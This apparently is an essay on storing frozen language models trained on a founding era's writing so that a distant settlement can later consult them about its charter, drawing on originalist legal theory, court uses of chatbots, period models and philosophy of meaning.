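# Language models as frozen interpreters of a founding text

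## The proposal, and the argument for it

A frozen interpreter is a language model that a community trains on the writing of its own time and then stores unchanged, so that later people can ask it what one of the community's documents means. The proposal concerns value texts, such as charters and constitutions, in which founders state the values they want people to follow later. The clearest case is a settlement bound for another star. Its charter might have to serve for centuries, among people who never saw the world in which the founders wrote it and have nobody left to ask about it.

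The words are easy to copy across that gap, but readers lose whatever the writers took for granted. *How to send a message to future civilizations*, in Scientific American, gives an extreme example: a piece of rock from Blombos cave in South Africa on which someone drew crosshatched red triangles 73,000 years ago. The lines survive, but nobody can tell whether they stood for mountains, recorded a seal harvest or were just a way to pass the time. Writing preserves more of its meaning, though less than it seems to. In *The Fixation Thesis*, which defends the view that a constitution's meaning is fixed when people adopt it, Solum (2015) has the reader imagine opening a letter from the thirteenth century. Some of the difficulty would be vocabulary, since "nice" meant "foolish" in the English of about 1300. But a dictionary of old senses would not be enough, because the content of a piece of writing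 always depends partly on the situation in which someone wrote it. Linguists study this dependence under the name of pragmatics, and *originalist methodology* treats it as common knowledge among lawyers.

Suppose the settlement's charter contains the clause "No person may be confined without a hearing". To the founders, persons are human beings with bodies, and confinement involves walls or guards. A hearing is an occasion on which the prisoner can answer in front of someone with the power to order a release. They want the clause to stop officials from locking people up at will. They write none of this down, because no reader they can imagine would need it. Three hundred years later, the settlement can copy a human mind into software and run the copy on a computer. An operator pauses one of these copies without a hearing. The computer stores its state, and the mind will notice no gap whether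 someone resumes it next week or in ninety years. The wording of the clause has survived intact, but it doesn't settle whether the operator has broken the charter.

Usage, shared beliefs, institutions and purposes of this unwritten kind make up a text's interpretive context, which archivists have no agreed way of preserving. In the Long Now Foundation's *linguistic data in the long view*, a linguist considers how language records might stay meaningful in the far future, but admits to having no solution and knowing of nobody who does. The frozen interpreter is a proposed way to preserve this context.

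### What a language model is, and what it means to freeze one

A language model is a program that predicts text. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) defines it as capturing statistical patterns in the word sequences of a particular body of writing and using them to estimate what comes next. In training, the program predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, so that the right token would have been more likely. It repeats this over billions of tokens. The resulting weights determine how the model responds to anything a user types later. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its builders intended no text to enter the training data.

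A raw predictor only continues passages. If it is given a question, it may well produce another question, since questions often come in lists. Post-training, which is further training on material such as sample exchanges and graded answers, turns the predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) carried out both stages of training for TypewriterLM, a model of the past with 7.24 billion weights and a 1913 cutoff. They built a collection of 54 billion tokens of old text for it. In post-training, they restricted every response to vocabulary from the historical source documents, to avoid teaching the model modern wording.

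Models that learn only from text written before a chosen historical date are called period models (some researchers say "vintage" or "history" models). They are the main evidence on whether a frozen interpreter could work, because a direct test would take three centuries. People today are in roughly the same position relative to 1913 as the settlers will be relative to their founders. The founders would have an advantage, though. Researchers have to build a period model from print that has survived and been scanned, while founders could train theirs on the spot, with all the text and computing power of their own day.

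Post-training is also when developers put stated values into a model. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in *Living constitutions*. Developers write a plain-text list of principles, train the model on answers revised to fit extracts from it, and then run a second phase in which the feedback comes from the document instead of human ratings. Founders could treat their charter this way, or they could keep it out of training and give it to the finished model to read. A model that learned the charter in post-training will read it partly as the people who ran that training understood it. Founders might want that, or they might fear that a few engineers' reading would be mistaken for everyone's.

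Freezing a model means stopping all further training. Its keepers store the weights with the program that runs them, and every consultation starts from the same stored file. What a user types affects only that conversation, not the weights. The AI company Anthropic has already committed to preserving its models' weights, though for other reasons. *Model weight preservation* describes this commitment as a welcome precedent but questions how much it achieves directly.

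One measurement comes up constantly in work on old and ageing models. Bits per byte expresses how surprising a text is to a model, and a higher figure means more surprise. The model assigns a probability to each token of a sentence given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence, and the negative natural logarithm of that product is the sentence's negative log-likelihood, in units called nats. To get bits per byte, divide by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), which converts nats to bits, and then by the length of the sentence in bytes:

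bits per byte = negative log-likelihood in nats ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)

For example, a 100-byte sentence, which in plain English is 100 characters, might have a negative log-likelihood of 69.3 nats. That is 69.3 ÷ 0.693 = 100 bits, or 1.0 bit per byte. The model gave that exact sentence a probability of one in 2 to the power of 100. A program that treated all 256 possible values of a byte as equally likely would score 8 bits per byte.

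Many researchers report perplexity instead, which turns the average surprise per token into an effective number of equally likely choices. Models split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities may not be comparable, whereas a byte is the same for every model. Neither measure shows that a model has a period's point of view. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a model of 1.2 billion weights trained solely on texts from 1800 to 1875. The model's perplexity on unseen Victorian prose was 45.4% lower than that of GPT-2, a general model from 2019, but larger present-day models scored lower still. Those models were trained on so much text that they predict Victorian prose well, but that text also covers later events.

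### The nearest published version

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman come closest to stating the idea, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Their broader argument is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years. Their discussion of storage is the part that bears on interpretation. Writing let people influence the future in a way their ancestors could not, and the people who wrote the Bible still influence the world far more than anyone who lived before writing. But writing has low bandwidth. The Bible's writers recorded too little of what they believed for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about a moral dilemma that a new technology creates.

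A stored mind, by contrast, could answer questions. If engineers learn to emulate a whole human brain in software, an institution could preserve its founders and question them at any level of detail. Failing that, it could preserve an artificial mind that had spent a long time with the founders, discussing how they wanted a concept to apply in edge cases, learning what the institution was for, and taking in a lot of data about them from which to predict their views. Digital error correction would keep the copy exact, and the institution could restart it from its original state whenever an unclear case came up. On this account, nuanced values as well as simple rules can survive without loss. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the storage part of their case solid, but they are less sure that systems that continue to learn would keep their original values.

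In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill applies the scheme to a constitution. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, stores the weights in several places, and occasionally reloads the original to check its successors. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton in place of a Supreme Court. These writers argue that the scheme will become feasible, but none recommends it without reservation. They worry that the same technique would preserve bad values just as well.

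A present-day language model falls short of the minds the proposal assumes, mainly in what it can learn rather than in how clever it is. The proposal's artificial interpreter learns what the founders think by talking with them, while a language model learns from what many people happened to publish. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, gives reasons to doubt that this is equivalent: a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them, the written record is a biased sample of what people did, and compressing it into one model may flatten the differences between groups. Founders could narrow this gap by recording long interviews about hard cases and adding the transcripts to the training text. A second shortfall is harder to repair, because a general intelligence could study a changed world for as long as it needed to, while a frozen language model has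 only its old weights and whatever description its users supply.

The language-model version gives the AI a smaller role than MacAskill's proposal, in which an AGI enforces the constitution. A frozen interpreter answers questions and leaves enforcement to people, so a wrong answer does damage only if someone acts on it.

Nobody appears to have published a full scheme for this more modest version, covering what to train the model on, how to keep it, how to brief it and what force its answers should have, but parts of one exist. *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations*, written for Scientific American by Franck Marchis of the SETI Institute and Ignacio López-Francos of NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes sending a curated language model to other stars so that whoever receives it can question it about humanity. It estimates that Llama-3-70B, an open model from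 Meta that takes up about 130 gigabytes, would take hundreds of years to transmit to Alpha Centauri at a plausible interstellar rate of 100 bits per second, while a version compressed to a few gigabytes would take less than twenty. It also suggests putting a model on a rugged computer aboard every spacecraft, which is how a settlement would do it. But the model is meant for aliens and has no charter to explain. *How AI Archives Could Offer a Window to the Past* proposes saving one language model a year so that later generations can consult the outlook of each era, but it doesn't involve a value text either.

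Those proposals lack legal authority, which is the subject of a thought experiment in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2025). A newly founded republic makes a state language model, Judge.AI, its only judge, and any citizen can ask it beforehand how it would rule on a planned action. Judge.AI is not frozen, though, because citizens who dislike a reading can petition the legislature to reword the statute or "patch" the algorithm. Kieffaber mostly leaves aside the theory that a text keeps the meaning it had at adoption.

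### Other ways to carry a meaning forward

A glossary would be far cheaper than a model. The founders could define "person", "confined" and "hearing" on a page at the back of the charter. But their definitions would cover only the doubts they foresaw, and the words in those definitions could change meaning too. A searchable archive of the era's writing would help more. Hashimoto (2023) describes one for the American founding, with 126,394 texts and more than 136 million words, which legal scholars and several courts, including the Supreme Court, have used as evidence on disputed terms. An archive has the advantage over a model that readers can see the evidence of how people used a word, but they would still have to work out how the word applies to a paused mind.

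Human teachers, each training the next, would know the settlement as it is and could explain the clause in the language of their day. But each would also be shaped by their own time, and none could go back to the first teacher to find out how much the lesson had changed.

An emulated founder would remove that difficulty but create another, because one founder's opinion is not the meaning of a text that many people adopted. No one can yet emulate a founder anyway. *The Foundry Project* tunes a modern model to speak like James Madison, but it reproduces a voice and a set of positions from 468,000 words of primary sources and some biographies. In a speech covered by the ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence could make originalist analysis easier, federal appeals judge says*, US federal appeals judge John Bush suggested that AI with a large enough database of historic writings might give a kind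 of expert opinion on what a phrase meant. He wanted the database to include personal letters so that it would reflect the public's understanding and not just the drafters'. He conceded that the technology was "not there yet".

The settlers could instead ask the best model of their own age to imagine itself in the founders' place, but research on current models suggests that it might not read the text as the founders did. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who favour using language models to interpret contracts, concede in *Generative Interpretation* (2023) that a model trained on everything is unlikely to read a 1924 contract as people read it in 1924, and may draw on facts the parties could not have known. Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) that prompting leading models to write as if from the past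 did not produce convincing historical prose. *The dynamics of meaning through time* (2025) found that models vary widely in how well they track changes in a word's sense over the past century. Better models may do better, but the settlers would still be relying on a model formed by their own world to identify how that world differs from the founders'.

A model that never stops learning has a worse version of the same problem. It would not need to be told about copied minds, because it would already have learned about them, but its understanding of "confined" would shift with its users', and nothing in the arrangement would reveal the shift. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) argues that self-modifying agents become harder to govern when their changes are fast and hard to reverse. Beltoft and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a document fixed at training time will eventually misrepresent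 its society, and they want a constitution that people keep revising. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a settlement could amend its charter every decade and still want a fixed record of what the earlier wording meant, if only to know what it was changing.

### Six premises

The case for a frozen interpreter needs all six of the following claims, most of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

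1. *The meaning of a value text depends on context that the text omits.* How much it depends varies by clause. When the US Constitution gives each state "two Senators", two means two, as *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning* observes, and a later reader needs little besides the words. "Confined" needs a good deal more.

2. *A language model of the founders' era holds enough of that context.* The bet here is that the rest of an era's writing contains what the charter leaves out. Court records, novels and letters would show whether people called a quarantined family confined, and why they feared detention without a hearing. There is some encouragement in a study that MBZUAI's *AI models are becoming cultural archives* describes, whose authors extracted cultural knowledge from language models in structured form. The worry is about assumptions so widely shared that nobody spelled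 them out anywhere, such as the assumption that a person is in one place at a time.

3. *Later people can keep the model and run it unchanged.* They need an exact copy of the weights and also a working machine, or instructions good enough to build one.

4. *They can tell the model about a changed world.* Someone has to write a briefing, the description of the new situation that the model receives along with the clause. "The operator halted a program" and "the operator put a woman to sleep for ninety years without asking her" could describe the same event, and each tilts the answer. The model must also make sense of things it has never met. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian had their Victorian model explain a computer, it came up with a "hypertrophied lung". That is an analogy of a period kind, and it would be a poor basis for a ruling.

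5. *The model then gives stable readings that respect what the text settles and what it leaves open.* Stability alone is cheap. Kieffaber accepts that where the words of a statute run out, Judge.AI might as well flip a coin, provided it announces the result in advance and sticks to it. That serves predictability, and it would be useless for recovering what founders meant. If an officer locks a settler in a storeroom with no hearing, the clause settles the matter. For the paused copy, a faithful reading might be that the purpose of the clause reaches anyone whom officials can put out of action at will, that the ordinary sense of "confined" involves being held somewhere, and that the founders had no view about copies. A model that turned this into a plain yes or no would be adding to the charter.

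6. *Later people can understand and check the answers, and have reason to follow them.* After three centuries the settlers may read the founders' language badly, in which case the interpreter's replies need interpreting as much as the charter did. Checking is hard even over a shorter distance: the two humanities scholars whom Grigorian and Yaghoobian consulted took about 40% of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine output. Reasons to obey are a separate matter again. Solum distinguishes the claim that a constitution's meaning is fixed at adoption from the claim that this meaning should constrain what people do later. A settler could accept every word the interpreter produced about the clause, agree that it was just what the founders had in mind, and still ask why that should decide what happens to the copy.

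## What the original meaning of a text is, and how much of it a model can hold

Suppose the settlers ask their frozen interpreter what "person" and "confined" originally meant. They might want to know what a reader in the founders' day would have understood the words to mean, what the drafters were trying to achieve, which cases the drafters had in mind, or what general idea the words stand for. American lawyers have argued over these questions since the 1980s, mostly about their own Constitution, because the answers differ in hard cases. The answers also differ for the paused copy.

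### Four senses of "original meaning"

Original public meaning is what a competent reader would have understood the text to say when it was adopted. It is now the leading standard among originalists, who share Solum's view that meaning is fixed at adoption. Gienapp (2024), in *Against Constitutional Originalism*, explains that this standard binds later interpreters to what the words would have communicated, not to the intentions, purposes or expected applications behind them.

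Originalists disagree about who the competent reader is. McGinnis and Rappaport (2024), in *What Is Original Public Meaning?*, trace the phrase back to the 1980s, when "public" meant only "expressed", as opposed to an author's secret intent. The idea that the reader is a layperson came later, in a 2008 paper by Solum. McGinnis and Rappaport prefer a reader who knows the law. They point out that an ordinary dictionary leaves it unclear what "unusual" adds to the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments", whereas the word had a fairly precise legal meaning at the time, "against long-settled practice".

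The meanings of "person" and "confined" in the charter depend on which reader we choose. A layperson of the founders' day would take "person" to mean a human being, which excludes a stored program. A lawyer of the same day would know that the law already treats companies as persons, so the word could cover anything the law recognises as holding rights. A layperson who reads "confined" would picture a locked door, but lawyers have long asked whether someone can be imprisoned without knowing it. An English appeal judge thought in 1919 that a sleeping man could be, while the American Law Institute's summary of tort law generally requires that the prisoner know of the confinement or suffer harm from it. A copy that notices no gap would have a claim under the English rule but might have none under the American one.

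The authors' intentions are what the people who wrote the charter were trying to bring about. Suppose the drafting committee's minutes show that its members had in mind governors who silenced their rivals by locking them up. If we interpret the clause by that aim, it plausibly covers a governor who silences a rival by pausing her. Intentions can also narrow a text. If three drafters privately agreed that "person" would exclude stowaways, an interpreter who follows intentions has a reason to exclude them. The agreement doesn't affect the public meaning, because no reader could have found it in the words. And a charter that hundreds of people debated may have no single intention behind it. One of the older objections to originalism that Gienapp lists is that Madison, Hamilton and Jefferson each thought something different.

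Expected applications are the particular cases the founders thought their text covered or left out. They would have thought of prisoners and mutineers, and perhaps quarantined passengers, but not copies, since nobody had made one. The US Supreme Court divided over how much weight to give such expectations in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which Pruss and Allen (2025) use as a test case in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of sex, and Justices Gorsuch and Alito both claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of its words. Gorsuch reasoned for the majority that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who was, has fired him partly because of his sex. He thought this was true whatever the legislators of 1964 foresaw. Alito answered that hardly any American alive in 1964 would have read the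 law that way.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated a concept from anyone's conception of it. He imagines a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has examples in mind and could probably give a theory of fairness if asked, but he wants his children to be fair rather than follow his theory where it is mistaken. Dworkin read the ban on cruel punishments in the same way, so for him the founders' acceptance of the death penalty didn't settle whether it was cruel. On this approach, "person" in the charter might mean anyone who can be wronged by being shut away, and the founders' belief that only human beings with bodies qualify would be a first attempt at applying the idea, which later people may correct. "Confined" might mean losing the power to act because someone else decides it, with locked rooms as the most familiar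 form. Pausing the copy would then very likely breach the charter. But the settlers would have a lot of freedom, because they choose how to describe the concept, and the copy has no protection if they describe a person as anyone with a body that others can hold.

All of these readings depend on context that the clause leaves out, so the first premise of the argument for a frozen interpreter holds, at least for words like these. But each reading depends on a different context: how laypeople spoke, how lawyers spoke, what the drafters feared, which cases were familiar, or how people argued about who counts as a person. Evidence alone can't determine which of these to use. Pruss and Allen go further, arguing that ordinary meaning is itself a construct. Its defenders present it as a discoverable fact, yet they attribute it to a hypothetical reasonable reader, and someone has to decide what that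 reader would take into account. For example, a pram in a park that bans vehicles fits one dictionary definition of "vehicle", a means of carrying something. But few people would call it a vehicle there, and fewer still if they considered the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

Pruss and Allen overstate the point a little, since no choice of context could make "confined" mean "fed", and much about past usage is plain fact. But they are right about the choice between kinds of meaning, so founders who want a single answer from their interpreter should write into the charter which kind they want later readers to follow.

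### Which of these a model could carry

Public meaning and expected applications should survive best in a model of the founders' era, but they will be hard to separate. In the founders' writing, "confined" appears near cells, sickbeds and quarters, and "person" near names, faces and hands. A model that learns those patterns learns both what the words could mean and what they usually applied to, with nothing in the patterns to distinguish the two. If settlers ask about the paused copy, the model may answer that a copy isn't a person because no person in the training text was ever a copy. That answer would treat the result of Alito's survey as a definition. A capable model could also use Gorsuch's method, starting from the definitions and accepting whatever results follow, but its users would have to know that this was an option and ask for it.

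The drafters' intentions will survive less well in the model, because the drafters wrote only a tiny share of their era's text and whatever they kept to themselves is nowhere in it. The settlement can easily remedy this by storing the drafting committee's minutes as an ordinary document and giving them to the model along with the question. The model can then use its background knowledge to interpret the intentions recorded in the minutes.

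A model holds many of an era's conceptions, because the era's writing is full of what people called cruel and whom they called persons. It doesn't hold the outcome of arguments that hadn't happened yet. But it may hold evidence on whether Dworkin's approach suits a given word. If novelists and judges of the founders' time argued about whether an ape or a machine was really a person, and nobody thought a dictionary could settle it, then people were using "person" as a word one could be wrong about. Anyone writing a charter in this century would leave a great deal of such evidence.

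### The case for usage statistics

The best-known case for treating a language model as evidence of public meaning comes from two concurring opinions by Judge Kevin Newsom. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, from the Eleventh Circuit (2024), an insurer had refused to cover James Snell after a child was hurt on a trampoline he had set into the ground. The policy covered "landscaping" without defining it, and Newsom couldn't find a single test in the dictionaries. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude paths and lights, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and had thought of as landscaping. ChatGPT's definition included practical as well as decorative changes, and its answer to the direct question was that the trampoline could count. Newsom's verdict on the method was a firm "maybe".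 ChatGPT's answers didn't affect the outcome, because the court decided the case on a statement in Snell's insurance application.

Newsom argued that the rule of ordinary meaning looks to how people talk, and that a language model learns from an enormous sample of people talking. GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on 400 to 500 billion words, by the estimate he cited, and he understood such data to range from dissertations to comment threads. He described the result as, in effect, a statistical map of usage. The model also responds to context, so it can distinguish a bat in an attic from a bat in a baseball player's hands. Newsom thought surveys of the public were wildly impractical for judges, and he noted the complaint that whoever compiles a searchable archive has too much discretion over what goes in. Models have an even greater advantage over surveys in the case of a settlement, because nobody can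 survey the founders once they are dead.

*United States v. Deleon*, also from the Eleventh Circuit (2024), comes closer to the charter's "confined". Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier while robbing a shop, and the federal sentencing guidelines increase the punishment when a robber has "physically restrained" someone. Precedent required the court to uphold the increase, but Newsom and his colleague Judge Rosenbaum both thought the precedent wrong. Rosenbaum argued from dictionaries that restraint can take many forms, that "physically" limits it to restraint of the body, and that pointing a gun applies no force to anyone's body. Newsom observed that no reputable dictionary he knew of defines the whole phrase, and he asked GPT, Claude and Gemini what it means, ten times each. The thirty answers were worded differently but shared what he called a common core: restraint by touch or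 by some tangible device. The variation alarmed him at first, but he came to see it as a point in the models' favour, because people stopped in the street would also word their answers differently and agree on the core.

The comparison with people in the street is weaker than it looks. Ten answers from one model show how much that model's predictions vary, not how much speakers differ, and three models trained on much the same internet text will tend to agree for that reason alone. The question also contained the word "physically", which must account for some of the agreement, and the charter's clause has no such adverb. If thirty answers about "confined" all mentioned walls and guards, the settlers would know that confinement usually involved them, but not whether someone could be confined without them.

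Even knowing the usage may not be enough, because judges who speak the same English can disagree about what a phrase means. In the Eleventh Circuit opinion, Rosenbaum counted at least five other federal appeals courts that required more than a pointed gun and a command to find that someone was physically restrained, and four others that agreed with her own court's broader reading. The legal profession also hasn't settled whether courts can use language models in this way. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Colorado Lawyer, August 2026) still poses that as a question.

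### Talk about words and use of words

Newsom assumed that a chatbot's answer reflects the usage its model has learned. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, dispute this. Training text contains ordinary uses of words, but also many statements about words, in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums, and plenty of those statements are wrong. They quote a contributor to a language-learning site who insists that "any" should always come before a singular noun, which the sentence "I have not eaten any blueberries" disproves. A chatbot asked for a word's ordinary meaning may be repeating such statements. Post-training can add more false statements about words. In a set of graded answers from the chip maker Nvidia, raters gave their second-highest helpfulness score to a reply that offered "ring", "wing" and "king" as rhymes for "flung".

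Waldon and colleagues rely on a 2023 study by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy for evidence that what a model says about language can differ from how it uses language. The models tested generally gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence such as "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". Yet when the researchers asked a model whether a sentence was good English, its answer could contradict those probabilities. Similarly, a model might give a very low probability to text that lists play equipment under landscaping, but still answer yes when a judge asks whether play equipment counts as landscaping.

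Asking about the past makes this worse. Waldon and colleagues warn that a model trained on plenty of text from 1791 may not draw on it when asked what a word meant then, and that a model with no such text can still produce a confident answer. A frozen interpreter trained only on text from the founders' era would avoid drawing on the wrong century, but it could still repeat that era's received opinions about words. Grammarians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often condemned expressions that everyone around them used, and a model trained on their period's writing would have learned the condemnations along with the expressions.

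The settlers would have a way round this that Newsom lacked, because they would hold the weights and could measure use directly. Suppose they give the model the beginning of a passage: "They drugged him and kept him asleep for a month. He had been". They then read off the probability of the next word, and find 0.002 for "confined" and 0.02 for "treated". "Treated" is ten times as likely, but it may simply be the commoner word. So they repeat the measurement with only "He had been", and find 0.0001 for "confined" and 0.01 for "treated", a ratio of one to a hundred. Dividing one ratio by the other shows what the drugging contributed:

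(0.002 ÷ 0.02) ÷ (0.0001 ÷ 0.01) = 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10

In this invented case, the drugging made "confined" ten times more likely relative to "treated". That would be some evidence that the founders' contemporaries could call an unconscious man confined, and it doesn't depend on the model's output about English usage. Correcting for how common a word is matters a good deal. Waldon and colleagues set a similar condition in their landscaping example, where a low probability is informative only when compared with those of activities that people mention about as often.

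The method works less well the further a case lies from what the founders wrote about. The model would assign a low probability to a passage about pausing a copied mind from its first words, and the figures for "confined" would mean little. The settlers could measure usage in similar cases, such as drugging or quarantine, but would have to reason by analogy from there. They should also keep both the raw predictor and the version post-trained to answer questions, because post-training changes the probabilities. Jonathan Choi, whose results Waldon and colleagues cite, found that the effect of post-training on judgements of ordinary meaning varied with the question and the family of models.

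One part of the critique is dated. Waldon and colleagues thought language models probably lacked the abstract reasoning needed to form their own generalisations about usage, but the studies behind that view, from 2023 and 2024, tested models that reasoned much less well than current ones. Still, better reasoning doesn't by itself give a model access to the statistics in its own weights. People reason well and are often wrong about how they speak, which is why linguists record conversations as well as asking questions. Waldon and colleagues also show that subtle changes in a question can reverse a model's answer, and James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein found similar instability in Arbel and Hoffman's work on contracts.

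Waldon and colleagues instead recommend using a model as a sparring partner, to find arguments about meaning that a judge has overlooked. This would suit a frozen interpreter well. If settlers ask it for the best case that a reader in the founders' day could have made for each side, they will learn where the text leaves room for disagreement, whereas asking for the ordinary meaning tends to hide this.

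### What kind of document a charter is

Gienapp's objection concerns the document more than its words, so even a perfect measurement of how "confined" was used would not answer it. He argues that originalists accept that a phrase may have changed its meaning since 1787, but rarely ask whether people then understood the Constitution to be a different kind of thing. Instead, they take today's idea of a constitution for granted and look up the document's words.

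Settlers could make the same mistake. They might treat the charter as a code in which each clause has a definite scope and anything outside it is allowed. The founders might have thought of it as a reminder of rights people already had. In that case, they never meant the wording to mark the limits of the right, and close study of "confined" would be irrelevant. The settlers would need to ask whether people had a right not to be put out of action at an official's whim, and the clause would be one piece of evidence that they did.

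A language model has an advantage here over a dictionary or a word search because it learns from whole arguments. Sermons, court reports and newspaper quarrels all show what people took a charter to be, if only through what they thought worth arguing about. But the settlers wouldn't know to ask about this, and people seldom state an assumption everyone around them shares. Post-training may also push the model in the wrong direction, since its sample exchanges mostly pair one question with one answer, which suits a charter read as a code better than one read as a reminder.

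Before they leave, the founders could put naive questions to the model, such as whether the list of rights is complete or whether a reader may appeal to a right that nobody wrote down. If an answer surprised them, they would have found an assumption they needed to record. This wouldn't catch every assumption, because the founders would have to think of the questions, and Gienapp argues that some questions don't occur to people until their world has changed.

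### Words that depend on the world

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a reason to think that even complete knowledge of usage could leave out part of what a word means. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) he imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have had the same thoughts about "water" and used the word in the same way. Putnam held that one was nonetheless talking about H2O and the other about XYZ, because what the word refers to depends partly on what is in the speaker's rivers.

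The argument applies to language models almost unchanged. We could train one model on everything written in English on Earth up to 1750, and another on the corresponding collection from Twin Earth, which matches it letter for letter. If both models start with the same weights and are trained the same way, they end up with identical weights. But "water" refers to different liquids in the two collections, so the weights alone can't fix what the word refers to.

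This matters for the charter if "person" works like "water". The word might refer to whatever underlying feature makes ordinary people count as persons, and that feature might be consciousness. We would then have to discover whether a copied mind has it, and the frozen interpreter's opinion would deserve about as much weight as a 1750 chemist's opinion about what water is. "Confined" seems different because confinement has no hidden nature to discover.

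Lawyers can reply that the law often follows usage rather than nature. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), one of the cases Newsom cites for the rule of ordinary meaning, the Supreme Court classed tomatoes as vegetables for tariff purposes because people spoke of them that way, whatever botanists thought. But it's less obvious that a guarantee of liberty can ignore who is conscious in the way that a customs duty can ignore botany.

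A better reply is that people show in their writing whether they mean a word to follow nature or convention. Someone who writes "we used to think whales were fish, but we were wrong" accepts that discoveries can correct how we apply the word "fish", and a model can learn that pattern as it learns any other. The interpreter could then report that the founders meant "person" to cover whatever has a mind of a certain sort, and the settlers could investigate what has one. Putnam thought ordinary speech already relied on a similar division of work, since most people who talk about gold leave it to experts to tell gold from its imitations. But nothing in the founders' lives may have forced them to choose between nature and convention. Their usage would then leave the question open, and a faithful interpreter would have to report that.

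### Prediction and understanding

The most sweeping objection is that what a language model does is not interpretation at all. Catanzaro, in *The Dead Law Theory*, holds that a model predicts likely sequences of symbols without access to their meaning, so asking it to interpret a law is a category error that better technology cannot fix. The reasoning is close to John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for matching symbols. Catanzaro puts much of the blame on originalists, because if meaning is past usage and interpreting a text means recovering that usage empirically, they have no grounds for rejecting a machine that measures it.

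One answer is that evidence can be useful without understanding anything. Judges have learned from dictionaries for centuries because the judges supply the understanding. This is a good defence of what Newsom did, because he spoke the same English as the people whose text had trained ChatGPT and could see for himself whether its definition of landscaping was sensible. But after three hundred years the settlers may have no such feel for the founders' words, and then there may be nobody in the consultation who understands them.

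Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer a different reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), based on the tradition that Putnam helped to found. People today can refer to Aristotle without having met him because their use of the name descends from its use by people who had. The text a model learns from has the same kind of history, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer too. If they are right, manipulating symbols doesn't cut a model off from the world as completely as Catanzaro supposes, although referring to something is still a good deal less than understanding it.

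The practical issue for the settlers is whether the interpreter's readings match what the founders would have accepted. The founders can test this while they are alive by putting new cases to a few hundred of their own people and, separately, to the model, then comparing the answers. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams did something similar when they tried different ways of asking ChatGPT which objects count as vehicles and chose one whose results came close to an earlier survey of 2,800 English speakers. Pruss and Allen object that this reconstructs a known result and discovers nothing. The founders could avoid this flaw by withholding half of the surveyed cases from whoever words the questions. A good score would not sway Catanzaro, who called reliability beside the point. But a model that did well on the withheld cases would be useful to the settlers whether or not it understood the cases,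 and the dispute would then be over how much authority to give it.

### Whose words, and a model of what

Anyone running such a test also has to decide whose answers count. Newsom admits in the Eleventh Circuit opinion that training data omit speech that never reaches the internet, and so may under-represent some groups. The gap is far wider for older text. The America that adopted the Constitution tolerated slavery and, as Gienapp notes, shut virtually all women out of political life. On any fair account of the public, an enslaved woman's understanding of "person" in 1787 is part of the word's public meaning, but hardly any of the surviving print records it.

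A settlement could record everyone, including people who never write anything, but it would struggle to collect enough text. If a thousand founders each wrote a thousand words a day, they would need more than a century to match the 54 billion tokens collected for the 1913 model TypewriterLM. Most of the training text would therefore have to come from people on Earth who never adopted the charter, and some of it would be written by machines. Waldon and colleagues think it likely that even raw predictors now learn partly from the output of earlier models. Catanzaro expects machine-written text to wear away the marginal claims first, and says these are the claims that life and liberty depend on. Freezing a model protects it only from machine text produced later, not from any already in its training data.

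Even if the founders solved all this and collected a fair sample of everyone's writing, they would still have to decide what a model trained on it is a model of, a question the computational linguist Thierry Poibeau has raised about historical models. Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed in 2024 that psychologists use models trained on historical text to study the minds of people who can no longer be surveyed. Strictly, though, such a model predicts the documents in its collection. Treating it as a model of the period's language assumes that the documents represent how people wrote and spoke. Treating it as a model of their minds also assumes that they believed what they wrote. This second assumption can fail, since many Victorians signed themselves "your obedient servant" as a formality.

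The gap between texts and minds matters least for claims about original public meaning, because a large body of texts can show what an expression conveys to readers who know the conventions. Victorian readers, for example, knew that "your obedient servant" was a formula. The gap matters more for claims about what the founders intended, and most for claims about what they would have felt on seeing a woman paused for ninety years, because no document in the collection records anyone's reaction to that.

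## How a model of a single period is built, and what leaks in

People who build period models have to settle many of the questions that founders would face, such as which texts to include and how a model should sound when it answers. They also have to keep out a great deal of text about what happened after the period, a problem that founders would not have.

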